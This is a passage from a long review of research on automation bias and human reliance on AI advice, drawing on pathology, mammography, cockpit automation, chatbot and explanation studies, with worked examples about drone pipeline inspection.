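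Kate Goddard, Abdul Roudsari and Jeremy Wyatt reviewed research on automation bias in 2012, much of it about systems that advise clinicians, and recommended counting reversed judgements. In the medical studies they reviewed, wrong advice overturned correct judgements in 6 to 11 per cent of cases. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, also cite a meta-analysis in which wrong advice raised the likelihood of an incorrect clinical judgement by 26 per cent. If that is a relative increase, clinicians who would misjudge 20 cases in 100 unaided would misjudge about 25 with wrong advice.

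### Anchoring on the machine's estimate

Advice can influence people without reversing their decision. In anchoring, which Tversky and Kahneman described in 1974, a number that people have seen pulls their own estimate towards it. Researchers measure the pull of a machine's estimate with the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (machine's estimate − first estimate).

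The weight of advice is 0 if a person ignores the advice and 1 if they adopt it completely. If a pathologist estimates that 10 per cent of the cells in an image are tumour cells, the AI estimates 40 per cent, and the pathologist settles on 20 per cent, they have moved 10 of the 30 points towards the AI's estimate, a weight of 0.33. One form of DNA test needs a sample with at least 25 per cent tumour cells. If the true figure is 12 per cent, the advice has made the estimate worse, but the pathologist still correctly judges the sample unsuitable. If they had settled on 30 per cent, the weight would be 0.67 and they would wrongly judge the sample suitable. Both cases involve anchoring, but only the second counts as automation bias.

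Rosbach and colleagues measured both effects in 28 people who worked in pathology, 25 of them qualified pathologists. The participants estimated the share of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI program. The researchers had trained the program, an image-recognition model, on breast cancer images. It was very accurate on about half the images in the study and made substantial errors on the rest. Participants had a limit of ten seconds per image for half of the images.

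| | No time limit | Ten seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Average error without AI, in percentage points | 13.6 | 15.3 |
| Average error with AI, in percentage points | 11.7 | 12.2 |
| Correct judgements reversed by wrong advice | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
| Average error in the reversed cases, in percentage points | 19.4 | 27.8 |
| Weight on the person's own first estimate | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Weight on the AI's estimate | 0.41 | 0.48 |

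The 38 reversals are about 7 per cent of all 560 assessments made with AI. The rate must be higher among cases where a reversal was possible, because the 560 include cases in which the AI was right or the first judgement was already wrong. The advice also led participants to correct 29 wrong judgements, fewer than the 38 correct ones it led them to reverse. A hospital that looked only at the average error would miss this, because the AI brought estimates closer to the truth on average.

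Time pressure made people give more weight to the AI, but it did not make reversals more common. Errors in the reversed cases were larger under time pressure, but each average comes from 19 cases that varied widely, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

The participants did not repeat the task without AI, so the experiment cannot show how many would have changed their minds anyway. Pathologists often disagree about tumour percentages, and someone who puts a sample at 24 per cent one week may put it at 27 two weeks later. Some of the 38 reversals may have come from this variation. A second look at the image could also bring an estimate closer to an accurate AI estimate without any anchoring. But a second look does not explain why participants also moved towards inaccurate AI estimates, though less strongly.

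If an adviser is independent and as accurate as the person, it is sensible to average the two estimates, giving the advice a weight of 0.5, so giving weight to advice is not in itself a bias. Rosbach and colleagues cite research showing that people usually give outside advice a weight of about 0.3, so they change their minds too little. The pathologists' weights were close to 0.5 overall, but they could not fully disregard the AI on the images where it performed poorly.

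### Whether expertise protects people

In the pathology experiment, people with more experience relied less on the AI. Reliance averaged 0.51 on the study's measure and fell by 0.06 with each step up a four-step experience scale, from under five years to over 15. People who were confident when working alone relied on the AI slightly less, but those who felt confident after using it had relied on it more. Confidence in a final answer may therefore come from the AI's agreement rather than the person's own evidence.

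*Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023) reported a larger effect. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes the design. The radiologists saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product, but the researchers had made them up. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to establish the system's credibility. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

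| Radiologist's experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got fewer than half the ratings right when the suggestion was wrong. The table compares right advice with wrong advice and has no baseline without advice, so part of each gap exists because correct suggestions helped people. The experiment also differs from a clinic because the advice was wrong so often, after initial suggestions that were all correct and encouraged trust.

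More experienced readers were less swayed by wrong AI advice in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, in which nine doctors checked brain scans for aneurysms, or bulging arteries. When the AI wrongly marked an aneurysm, the share of scans that inexperienced readers rated as clearly normal fell from 63 to 23 per cent. It fell from 60 to 47 per cent for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63 per cent for very experienced readers. Each group gave only 30 ratings of such scans, so this is weak evidence that experts are immune to the AI's errors.

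People's stake in the task also seems to matter. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) compared nine studies that found automation bias with four that did not. All four that found no bias gave experts a task that matched their work, and the studies that found bias in experts doing matched tasks found much weaker bias. Many of the others used online workers, who earn more by finishing quickly and may know nothing about the subject, such as whether a criminal will reoffend. The mammography experiment shows that experts doing familiar work can still follow wrong advice, but a figure from online workers is a poor estimate of how often experts do so.

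Experts may also resist advice in one part of a task and follow it in another. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a 2026 simulation, trainee radiologists rated breast images and chose each patient's treatment plan. A language model estimated the cancer risk, sometimes wrongly. When trainees rated an image correctly despite a wrong estimate, they still changed the treatment plan to follow the estimate in 19.4 per cent of cases. They gave a wrong rating but chose the right plan in 4.3 per cent of evaluations. A company that checks only whether its drone operators classify images correctly could miss this error, because an operator might recognise a harmless mark and still send out a crew on the software's recommendation.

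### Cognitive surrender to a chatbot

Clinical software usually gives a rating or a number, whereas a chatbot can give a complete answer with reasons. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting such an answer with little scrutiny. They distinguish this from offloading, in which someone hands over part of a task, such as a sum, but keeps thinking about the whole.

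Participants tried to solve puzzles like the one about the bat and the ball, which have a tempting wrong answer. Some could also consult a chatbot running GPT-4o, a model that OpenAI released in 2024. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong one to others, each with a short explanation. The chatbot's error rate therefore doesn't measure how often GPT-4o would get such puzzles wrong without those instructions.

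In the first experiment, with 359 people, those without the chatbot solved 45.8 per cent of the puzzles. Those who had it solved 71.0 per cent when it was set to be right and 31.5 per cent when it was set to be wrong. They consulted it on just over half the puzzles. When they did, they followed right answers 93 per cent of the time and wrong ones 80 per cent of the time. They also rated their confidence at 77 out of 100, compared with 65 for the people without it, although about half the chatbot's answers were wrong.

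The 80 per cent figure overstates how often the chatbot misled people, because many would have given the tempting answer anyway. The fall in accuracy from 45.8 to 31.5 per cent is a fairer measure, but it includes puzzles on which people did not consult the chatbot. If the chatbot's availability made no difference on those puzzles, accuracy on the others fell by 14.3/0.53, or about 27 percentage points.

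Shaw and Nave found that a limit of 30 seconds per puzzle reduced accuracy but didn't make people more likely to follow the chatbot's wrong answers, which they did about three-quarters of the time with or without the limit. In another experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned straight away whether they had been right. These participants rejected the chatbot's wrong answers 42 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for the others. But they solved only 45.5 per cent of the puzzles on which the chatbot was set to be wrong, compared with 64.2 per cent of those they had to solve alone.

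These results show that people often adopt a chatbot's wrong answers, but not that they stop thinking, because someone could read the chatbot's explanation carefully and find it convincing. Measuring what people read and check would help separate these two possibilities. Participants who trusted AI more followed more wrong answers, as one would expect in either case.

### The effort of correcting a machine

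Rejecting advice often takes more work than accepting it. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) varied this extra work in an experiment with 2,784 US adults. Participants checked carbon dioxide emissions figures that an AI had supposedly taken from tables in company reports. The researchers had chosen the figures themselves to control which ones were wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review for governments, cites the experiment as evidence of automation bias in work with AI.

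Some participants only had to mark a suggestion as wrong, while others also had to supply the correct figure. The second group corrected fewer errors and accepted more wrong suggestions. Under the checking rule, they found fewer errors because each one they found meant extra work. The drone operator would have the same incentive if approving a flight plan took one click but rejecting it required writing a paragraph.

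Attitudes to AI predicted performance better than age, sex or any other demographic factor. People who had expressed doubts about AI in a survey a week earlier found more errors and were more accurate. The researchers did not assign these attitudes, so making people more sceptical would not necessarily improve their work. Scepticism would also be less useful with a more accurate AI, because sceptics may change correct suggestions.

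### When people reject good advice

Rejecting correct machine advice can be as harmful as automation bias. In the West Point study, both cadets and the public rejected correct advice more often than they followed wrong advice. The cadets showed less automation bias than the public but were no more willing to accept correct advice. How often people make each error depends partly on how often the advice is right, because a more accurate machine gives people more good advice to reject.

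Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey introduced the term "algorithm aversion" in 2015. In several of their experiments, people used information from business students' applications to predict how well the students would do. Some participants first saw a statistical model's predictions and the actual results. Everyone then chose whether their bonus would depend on the model's predictions or a person's. Those who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it, even though it predicted better than people did. They had seen it make mistakes, and they seemed to forgive a person's mistakes more easily.

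In 2019, Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore reported "algorithm appreciation", a tendency to rely more on advice from an algorithm than on the same advice from people. In one experiment, participants estimated a man's weight from a photograph, then saw another estimate and could revise their own. The researchers attributed the same number either to an algorithm or to other people. On average, participants moved about 45% of the way toward it if they thought it came from an algorithm and about 30% if they thought it came from people.

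Logg and colleagues' participants had not seen the algorithm make a mistake, which helps to explain the difference in results. In Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments, people who had not seen the model perform often chose it too, so seeing an error seems to matter more than a general dislike of machines. The order in which people see a system's strengths and weaknesses also matters. Beck and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment in which people relied on a system more, and made more errors, if they saw its strengths first. The radiologists who began with ten correct suggestions also saw the system's strengths first.

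Self-confidence also affects whether people follow machine advice, as Lee and Moray's model of manual and automatic control predicts. In Logg and colleagues' experiments, participants' preference for the algorithm weakened when the alternative was their own judgement instead of a stranger's. National security experts gave algorithmic advice less weight than other people did, which made their forecasts less accurate.

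In 2019, Noah Castelo, Maarten Bos and Donald Lehmann found that people trusted algorithms less for tasks that seemed subjective, such as recommending a romantic partner, than for tasks that seemed to depend on facts. But Logg and colleagues found that people preferred algorithms even for predicting romantic attraction, so the subject of a task does not by itself determine how people will react.

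An operator can show both tendencies with the same machine, accepting every flag until the software misses an obvious leak and then ignoring correct ones. Dietvorst and colleagues found in a 2018 paper that people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly, which suggests one way to reduce the second tendency. The pipeline company could let operators adjust a drone's planned route within safe limits, which may keep them from abandoning the planner after one bad route.

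### Whether people and AI together beat the better of the two

Companies often keep a person in charge of an AI's decisions because they expect the two together to do better than either alone. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone tested this in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two working alone. The shortfall was 0.23 standard deviations, which is fairly small.

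When people alone did better than the AI alone, combining them produced better results than either alone, but when the AI did better, adding a person usually made the result worse.

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

If the person and the AI erred independently, at least one of them would be right about 95 per cent of the time for the birds and 88 per cent for the reviews. Someone who always knew which to believe could reach those figures. The bird-watchers came close, but the people judging reviews did worse than if they had accepted every answer from the AI, presumably because people who are barely better than chance at a task have little basis for deciding when the AI is wrong. Douer and Meyer's students had the same problem with the better classifier.

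Human-AI combinations lost most on tasks that involved choosing among options. They did better on tasks that involved creating something, such as text or images, but only about one result in ten came from such tasks. The experiments used AI systems from 2023 or earlier. If AI has since overtaken people on more tasks, the meta-analysis would predict losses on more of them, though better ways of dividing the work could change that.

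An average over experiments also leaves out some reasons for keeping a person involved. People can notice when conditions change, as Kahneman and Klein point out, and someone has to be accountable for the decision. But if the person is there to make decisions more accurate, the company should compare the person and the AI together with each alone.

### Remedies for following bad advice

A cognitive forcing design makes people think before they accept advice. Zana Buçinca, Maja Barbara Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos compared three such designs in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). They asked 199 people to make meals healthier by replacing the ingredient highest in carbohydrates, and a simulated AI offered suggestions. In one design, people had to decide before they saw the suggestion. In another they had to wait for it, and in the third they saw it only if they asked.

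People with these designs followed fewer wrong suggestions than people who saw the suggestion and an explanation straight away, though they still followed some. The designs helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than those who don't. People also liked these designs less, and gave the worst ratings to the ones that reduced overreliance most. A company that chooses a design by asking operators which they prefer may therefore pick the one that leads to the most errors. Operators who dislike a design may also find ways around it over months of use, such as entering a random first answer, which a single session would not reveal.

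Deciding first could also make people hold on to a wrong answer. A company should test the design on both correct and wrong advice, using all four results in the table of reversed judgements. If the operator is much less accurate than the machine, rejecting more of its advice would do more harm than good.

Warnings have had mixed results. All the students in Skitka, Mosier and Burdick's experiments heard that the aid could be wrong, and most still followed some wrong instructions. In the 2000 experiment, students told only that they could check the aid followed 64 per cent of its wrong instructions. Those told that they must check it followed 55 per cent, which was not a statistically significant improvement. Those also taught about automation bias and the two kinds of error followed 43 per cent. Adding the word "Verify" to each instruction on the screen made no difference.

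None of these measures reduced the number of unannounced events that the students missed, plausibly because an instruction gives people something to check, but nothing reminds them to look for an event that the aid does not announce. Training about wrong advice may therefore not reduce missed faults, and operators need separate help with those, such as the planted test images.

Making people accountable has also produced mixed results. Telling some of the pilots they would have to answer for their performance had no significant effect. But pilots who reported feeling accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors, whichever group they were in. They may have been more careful people already. *Check the box!*, a study of automation bias in hiring, cites another flight simulation in which making people responsible for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions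 reduced the bias. The effect may depend on whether people have to answer for accuracy or for speed. Professional pilots may also already feel accountable, which would leave less for an experimenter to add.

Paying participants for accuracy had no consistent effect on its own in Beck and colleagues' experiment. Payment helped in Shaw and Nave's experiment, where participants also learned after each puzzle whether they had been right. The effects of payment and feedback cannot be separated in that experiment, but feedback may have made the difference, since money cannot help people who do not know which answers they are getting wrong.

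The pipeline operator does not have time to judge all 1,000 images before seeing the software's answers. The company could instead mix the 40 or so images that the software flags with 40 that it does not, and show all 80 without the flags. The operator would judge each image and then see the software's answer, which would take 80 minutes a day at a minute per image. The unflagged images are needed because an operator who knew that every image had been flagged would already know the software's answers.

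## Laboratory experiments on mental models and explanations

Whether people follow a machine's advice depends partly on what they think it can do. Researchers can find errors in people's mental models by creating situations in which the machine does not behave as people expect. They have also tried to correct these errors with explanations, confidence figures and displays of the machine's plans.

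### Pilots and autopilot modes

An airliner's automatic systems have many modes, each of which controls the plane differently. Sarter and Woods, in *How in the World Did We Ever Get into That Mode?*, argue that this flexibility burdens pilots, who must know what each mode does and keep track of which one is active. A mode error is an action that would be right in another mode but is wrong in the active one. An automation surprise occurs when the machine does something its operator did not expect, or fails to do something the operator expected.

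In an experiment that Nadine Sarter and David Woods published in 1994, 20 airline pilots flew a simulated Boeing 737-300 from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Fourteen had about 1,000 hours of experience in highly automated aircraft on average, and six were finishing their training. Few had trouble with routine tasks such as changing the route. Just before take-off, the researchers asked each pilot how they would abandon the take-off at 40 knots with the autothrottle on. The autothrottle sets engine power by moving the throttle levers. Sixteen pilots said they would pull the levers back, reverse the engines' thrust and brake. This is how that plan goes wrong:

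1. The pilot starts the take-off, and the autothrottle moves the levers forward to full take-off power.
2. At 40 knots, the pilot pulls the levers back.
3. The autothrottle is still in a mode that sets take-off power, so it moves the levers forward again unless the pilot holds them back.
4. The engines push the plane forward while the pilot is trying to stop it.

At 64 knots, the autothrottle changes mode by itself, and the levers then stay where the pilot puts them. At 70 knots the pilot can therefore just move the levers, but at 40 the pilot must first disconnect the autothrottle. Four pilots said they would disconnect it, one of them only because he thought it was standard procedure. Three others could describe what the autothrottle was doing but did not apply this knowledge to the emergency. Sarter and Woods call such knowledge "inert", and they recommend training pilots to use what they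 know in realistic situations.

The pilots described the procedure instead of carrying it out, so some might have noticed the levers moving and corrected the mistake in time. But some pilots in the study also reacted slowly to events that did occur. During the final descent, the researchers switched off the glideslope, a radio signal that guides the plane down to the runway. Its marker disappeared from the display, and some pilots took several minutes to notice, although they were looking at that display. A designer should therefore mark a lost signal by adding something to the screen, such as a red cross, because people easily overlook something that has disappeared.

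Many of the pilots did not know that their mental models had gaps. "I never knew that I did not know this," one said afterwards. Pilots can work for years with a few familiar modes and discover a gap only when an unusual situation arises. Asking operators whether they understand a machine is therefore a poor test of their understanding. A company could instead describe an unusual situation and ask them what the machine will do next.

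Sarter and Woods (2000), in *Team play with a powerful and independent agent*, studied pilots in a simulator of the Airbus A320, a more automated aircraft. Mode errors and surprises still occurred, and pilots had more opportunities to intervene late or not at all. When a machine changes modes by itself, an operator can get into trouble without pressing anything.

A label on the screen may not be enough to make people notice an automatic mode change. In a 2007 study, Sarter, Randall Mumaw and Christopher Wickens tracked the eyes of 20 Boeing 747-400 pilots in a simulator. The pilots watched speed, height and other basic flight information much more than the mode labels, and often missed automatic mode changes. Some looked at a label without working out what it meant for the flight. In a 1999 simulator study, Aaron Sklar and Sarter signalled unexpected mode changes with a vibration that pilots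 could feel. Pilots detected more of the changes and responded faster than with visual signals alone, and the vibration did not interfere with their other visual tasks. A vibration can draw attention to a change, but operators who do not know what the new mode does will still need to find out.

### The expectation of a near-perfect machine

People often expect too much of a machine at first. In 2002, Dzindolet, Pierce and colleagues reported three experiments in which nearly 275 students judged whether photographs contained a camouflaged soldier. The students rated automatic aids more highly than human helpers, but they were more likely to reject an automatic aid's help when they should have used it. Dzindolet and colleagues explained this by a "perfect automation" schema, an expectation that machines make almost no mistakes. People who expect a human helper to make mistakes learn little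 from seeing one, but a machine's mistake contradicts their expectations.

An operator who abandons new software after a single error may be reasoning well if the error comes at the start, but is probably overreacting if it follows a long good record. Suppose an operator thinks there is a 95 per cent chance that new drone software makes one error in 1,000 images and a 5 per cent chance that it makes one in ten. If the first image contains an error, Bayes' rule raises the chance that the software is the error-prone kind from 5 to 84 per cent. If the same error comes after 50 correct images, the chance is only about 3 per cent, because error-prone software would almost certainly have failed sooner.

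The kind of error also affects trust. In a 2006 experiment, Poornima Madhavan, Douglas Wiegmann and Frank Lacson gave people equally reliable aids that made errors on either easy or difficult targets. People trusted and relied on an aid less when it missed targets that they could easily see themselves. Zhang and colleagues point out that people notice errors more readily on easy tasks. The errors people notice are therefore a biased sample of the machine's performance. A drone operator who sees the software mistake a puddle for a leak may conclude that it cannot find leaks, although the images that are difficult for machines are often different from those that are difficult for people.

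People with high expectations of a machine can still notice changes in its reliability. Zhang and colleagues describe a simulated baggage X-ray task in which the aid's reliability fell from 100 to 80 per cent, rose from 60 to 80, or stayed at 80. People adjusted their estimates of its reliability in the right direction, and those with high expectations of automation were more sensitive to the change. But in another experiment, by Stephanie Merritt and others, people who adjusted their estimates and trust as the aid changed were no better at the task or at identifying the aid's failures. An operator who knows that an aid is wrong one time in five still has to work out which answers are wrong.

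### Learning where an AI fails

To decide which of an AI's answers to check, people need to know its error boundary, the line between cases it gets right and cases it gets wrong. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2019), Gagan Bansal, Besmira Nushi and colleagues tested how people learn this boundary. Online participants could either accept a simulated AI's judgement of whether a factory object was defective or have the correct answer worked out. Accepting a correct judgement earned them 4 cents, accepting a wrong one cost them 16 cents, and having the answer worked out earned them nothing.

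If the AI was right 80 per cent of the time, someone who accepted every judgement would earn nothing on average, since 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0. Someone who knew exactly when the AI was wrong would accept only the correct judgements and earn 3.2 cents per object. The participants lacked the expertise to judge the objects themselves, so their earnings depended on what they learned about the AI.

Participants did better when the AI had a simple error boundary, for example when it made mistakes only on small blue objects, than when several unrelated combinations of features caused errors. They also did better when the AI failed consistently. If it fails on only half the small blue objects and on a few others, people have trouble telling a pattern from coincidence. Objects with more features made learning harder because there were more possible patterns to consider.

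Two AIs with the same accuracy can therefore differ in usefulness. If drone software misses leaks only on frosty ground, the operator can concentrate on frosty mornings. If the same number of errors are scattered across all weather, the operator has to check everything or miss some of them. But a real error boundary may not involve any feature that people have a name for. *Rapid Trust Calibration through Interpretable and Uncertainty-Aware AI* (Tomsett, Preece and colleagues, 2020) points out that the boundary is hard to grasp when the AI works from complex data such as images. The participants also learned of each error immediately, which a drone operator often would not.

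### When a better AI makes the team worse

A software update can move the error boundary. In *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019), Bansal, Nushi and colleagues used the same kind of task but replaced the AI with a more accurate version partway through. People earned more when the new version made errors only where the old one had, but when it made errors in new places they earned less than with the old version, because they kept accepting judgements that had become unreliable.

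The same can happen with the software that plans the drones' flights. Suppose it produces 1,000 plans, and the operator has learned that the old version often fails on windy days. The operator reviews only the 100 windy-day plans, and each review has an 80 per cent chance of catching the problem if the plan is bad. The update greatly improves planning for wind but introduces a fault near power lines.

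| Type of flight | Plans | Bad plans, old version | Bad plans, new version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windy day | 100 | 50 | 5 |
| Calm day, near power lines | 200 | 2 | 30 |
| Calm day, elsewhere | 700 | 7 | 7 |
| All flights | 1,000 | 59 | 42 |
| Bad plans that get past the operator | | 19 | 38 |

The planner's accuracy rises from 94.1 to 95.8 per cent, but the number of bad plans that get through doubles from 19 to 38. With the old version, reviews stop 40 of the 50 bad windy-day plans, so ten get through, along with all nine bad calm-day plans. With the new version, reviews stop four of the five bad windy-day plans, so one gets through, along with all 37 bad calm-day plans.

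Telling the operator about the change would only partly solve the problem. If the operator reviewed all 200 power-line plans instead of the windy-day ones, only 18 bad plans would get through, but this would take twice as many reviews. With time for only 100 reviews, the operator could expect to stop 12 of the 30 bad plans near power lines, and 30 bad plans in all would get through. The new planner makes fewer errors, but they are harder to catch because they are spread over more flights.

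Bansal and colleagues propose a compatibility score:

compatibility = cases that both versions get right / cases that the old version gets right.

In this example, the old planner gets 941 plans right. If 14 of the new version's 42 bad plans were already bad under the old planner (nine on calm days and five on windy days), the new version makes 28 new errors. Compatibility is then 913/941, or 97 per cent. Despite this high score, all 28 new errors occur in cases the operator has stopped checking, so a company should also check where the new errors occur.

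Bansal and colleagues found that ordinary retraining did not ensure compatibility on three real datasets, on reoffending, hospital deaths and credit. They then penalised new errors more heavily during training, which improved compatibility, sometimes with little loss of accuracy. A company that updates its planner can use this method or hold back an update until its operators have practised with it.

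Without help, people may be slow to correct their mental models. In *Trust Calibration for Joint Human/AI Decision-making in Dynamic and Uncertain Contexts*, Marusich, Files and colleagues review evidence that trust can lag well behind a change in reliability. They also note that people adjust their trust less and less as they gain experience with a steady system. A system update may therefore come when operators have largely stopped learning about the machine.

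One remedy is to alert people when their behaviour suggests that they rely on a machine too much. Kazuo Okamura and Seiji Yamada tested this in *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* (2020). In their experiment, 116 people used a simulated drone to inspect roads for potholes. The drone's reliability changed with the weather, and participants chose whether to use its automatic inspection or inspect the roads themselves. When a participant kept choosing automatic inspection after it had become unreliable, a simple cue on the screen prompted many to reconsider. The program can give such a cue only if it can detect that reliability has fallen. It could do so for a known problem like fog, but not for a fault that nobody has discovered.

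### Generalising from a language model's answers

People can't try a large language model on every task before using it, so they judge it by what they have seen it do. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024), Keyon Vafa, Ashesh Rambachan and Sendhil Mullainathan studied how people do this by collecting about 19,000 judgements across 79 kinds of task. Participants learned whether one question had been answered correctly, then judged how likely another was to be answered correctly. Their judgements followed patterns that a computer program could predict.

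These patterns work for people because human skills tend to go together. Someone who can solve a university physics problem can almost certainly add up a restaurant bill, but a language model may succeed at the first and fail at the second. Vafa and colleagues then compared people's expectations with the performance of several models, including OpenAI's GPT-4. When mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models could do worse on the questions people would choose to give them. People become cautious with a weaker model because it fails often, but they come to trust a stronger one, which may then fail where they do not expect it.

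In *Human Learning about AI*, Bnaya Dreyfuss and Raphaël Raux found that people treated an AI's failure on a task that humans find easy, or its success on one that humans find hard, as strong evidence of its overall ability. This tendency can lead people to give up a useful AI or trust a poor one, and it helps explain the reaction to aids that miss easy targets. A company introducing a language model should therefore show operators examples from the tasks they will give it, since a few impressive answers to other questions would mislead them.

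The style of an answer can also mislead people. In *What large language models know and what people think they know* (2025), Mark Steyvers and colleagues showed people answers and explanations from the language models GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o. People overestimated how often the answers were right and had trouble telling right answers from wrong ones. Longer explanations made them more confident, although the answers were no more accurate.

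The researchers then rewrote the explanations so that the wording matched the model's own estimate of how likely it was to be right. People's confidence became more accurate, and they distinguished better between right and wrong answers. This suggests that a language model may contain useful information about its uncertainty that isn't reflected in its usual wording. However, the method works only as well as the model's estimate, and the experiment used questions with known answers. Such an estimate is hard to compute for a long report that mixes correct and incorrect claims.

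The exact wording an AI system uses to express uncertainty affects how much people rely on its answers. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), by Sunnie Kim and colleagues, 404 people answered medical questions with help from an imaginary AI search engine. When the engine's answers began with first-person phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with them less often and answered correctly more often. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant.

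Evidence about fluency is less direct. In a 1999 experiment that did not involve AI, Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz found that people were slightly more likely to judge a statement true if its colour made it easy to read. Language models produce fluent text whether or not it is correct, so a reader who has learned to associate clumsy writing with careless thinking loses a useful clue. The size of this effect on people who use such models at work is unknown.

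### Explanations

An explanation might help people notice a machine's errors, but it can also make wrong advice more persuasive. In *The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003), students who saw an automatic aid make errors distrusted it even if it was reliable. Telling them why it might err restored their trust and made them rely on it more, including when it did not deserve that trust. Knowing why errors happened did not enable them to identify each one.

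More recent experiments have produced similar results. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal and colleagues asked people to judge the tone of reviews and answer law-school admission questions with an AI's help. The AI was about as accurate as the people, which gave them a good chance of correcting each other's mistakes. On some tasks, people and the AI did better together than either did alone, but explanations brought no further improvement. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong.

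Understanding how a model works may not help people correct its mistakes either. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), by Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, reports experiments in which 3,800 people estimated New York apartment prices with the help of a simple statistical model. Some saw how the model calculated each price, while others saw only the result. Those who saw a simple calculation were better at predicting the model's estimates. But people who saw the model's workings were worse at correcting its large mistakes on unusual apartments. The researchers suggest that the extra information distracted them from the apartments' odd features.

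Explanations did help in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), by Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues. Across five studies, 731 people had to find the exit of a maze, and a simulated AI suggested an answer. In difficult mazes, people accepted fewer wrong answers when an explanation made the suggested route easy to check. Such explanations made little difference in easy mazes, which people could solve with little effort. Larger rewards for correct answers also reduced overreliance.

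These results fit the checking rule. A line drawn through a maze makes the AI's answer easier to check, because anyone can follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall. An explanation of a review's tone may highlight the word "great", but the reader still has to read the sentence to see whether the writer meant it sarcastically. The highlight supports the AI's answer but doesn't make an error much easier to find.

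An explanation can make reviews cheaper but less effective. In the earlier flight-plan example, a $2 review that found 80 per cent of bad plans was worth making if a bad plan cost more than $250. Suppose a persuasive written explanation cuts the cost of a review to 50 cents but leads operators to find only 40 per cent of bad plans. Reviews are now worth making if a bad plan costs more than $125, so more of them are justified, but each catches half as many errors. A company that measured only review time would consider the explanation a success and miss the drop in errors caught.

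Language models make this problem more common because they can produce a fluent explanation for almost any answer. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) tested 308 people and found that explanations increased reliance on both correct and incorrect answers. People relied less on incorrect answers when they also saw sources or when the explanation contained inconsistencies. Sources give people something to check outside the answer. Designers would not want to add inconsistencies on purpose, but they could highlight any that occur.

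In a 2023 experiment by Chenglei Si and colleagues, people checked factual claims using either ChatGPT's explanations or passages retrieved from Wikipedia. They were about equally accurate with either and faster with the explanations, but they tended to follow the explanations when these were wrong. A company that uses explanations to save time should therefore ask for independent evidence when an error would be serious.

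The drone software could show today's thermal image beside last month's, mark the patch that has changed and display the ground temperature. An operator could then see whether frost had cooled the whole area. This would probably help more than a written explanation that the software had found "a thermal pattern consistent with a leak", which would sound just as convincing if frost had caused the pattern.

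How useful an explanation is also depends on what the operator already knows. In an example from Tomsett and colleagues, an AI identifies a military vehicle by its camouflage. An analyst who knows that the enemy paints different vehicles in the same pattern can see that this is a poor reason. But if the pattern is new to the AI, its explanation may be meaningless, and the analyst also needs a warning that the image is unlike anything in the AI's training data. The example is hypothetical, so it does not show how often analysts would notice the problem.

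### Displayed confidence

A confidence figure can direct an operator's attention to the answers most likely to be wrong. It is calibrated if it matches the AI's actual success rate, so that about 90 in 100 answers marked "90 per cent" are right. It must also tend to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. Software that is right 90 per cent of the time and marks every answer "90 per cent" is perfectly calibrated, but its figures don't help the operator choose which answers to check.

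Suppose instead that the software marks 800 of 1,000 answers "97.5 per cent" and the other 200 "60 per cent", and that these figures are accurate. It still makes 100 errors, but 80 of them are in the smaller group. An operator who checks those 200 answers and catches 80 per cent of the errors in them lets 36 errors through. An operator who checks 200 answers chosen at random, with the same detection rate, lets 84 through on average. The software is equally accurate in both cases, so the improvement comes from the difference in error rates between the two groups.

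Confidence displays have worked well when people could act on them. In 2006, John McGuirl and Sarter tested 30 pilots with an aid that diagnosed whether ice was affecting a plane's wings or its tail, two problems that need opposite responses. Some pilots knew only the aid's overall reliability, while others saw its confidence change during the flight. The second group stalled less often and were more likely to reverse their response when the aid was wrong.

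Trust that better matches an AI's reliability does not always lead to better decisions. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (2020), Yunfeng Zhang, Vera Liao and Rachel Bellamy asked people to predict strangers' incomes with an AI's help. People who saw the AI's confidence followed it more often when its confidence was high, but their final answers were no more accurate overall. When the AI's confidence was low, the participants usually had no better information. Similarly, a low-confidence warning on a drone image is useful only if the operator can inspect the pipe another way or has information that the software lacks.

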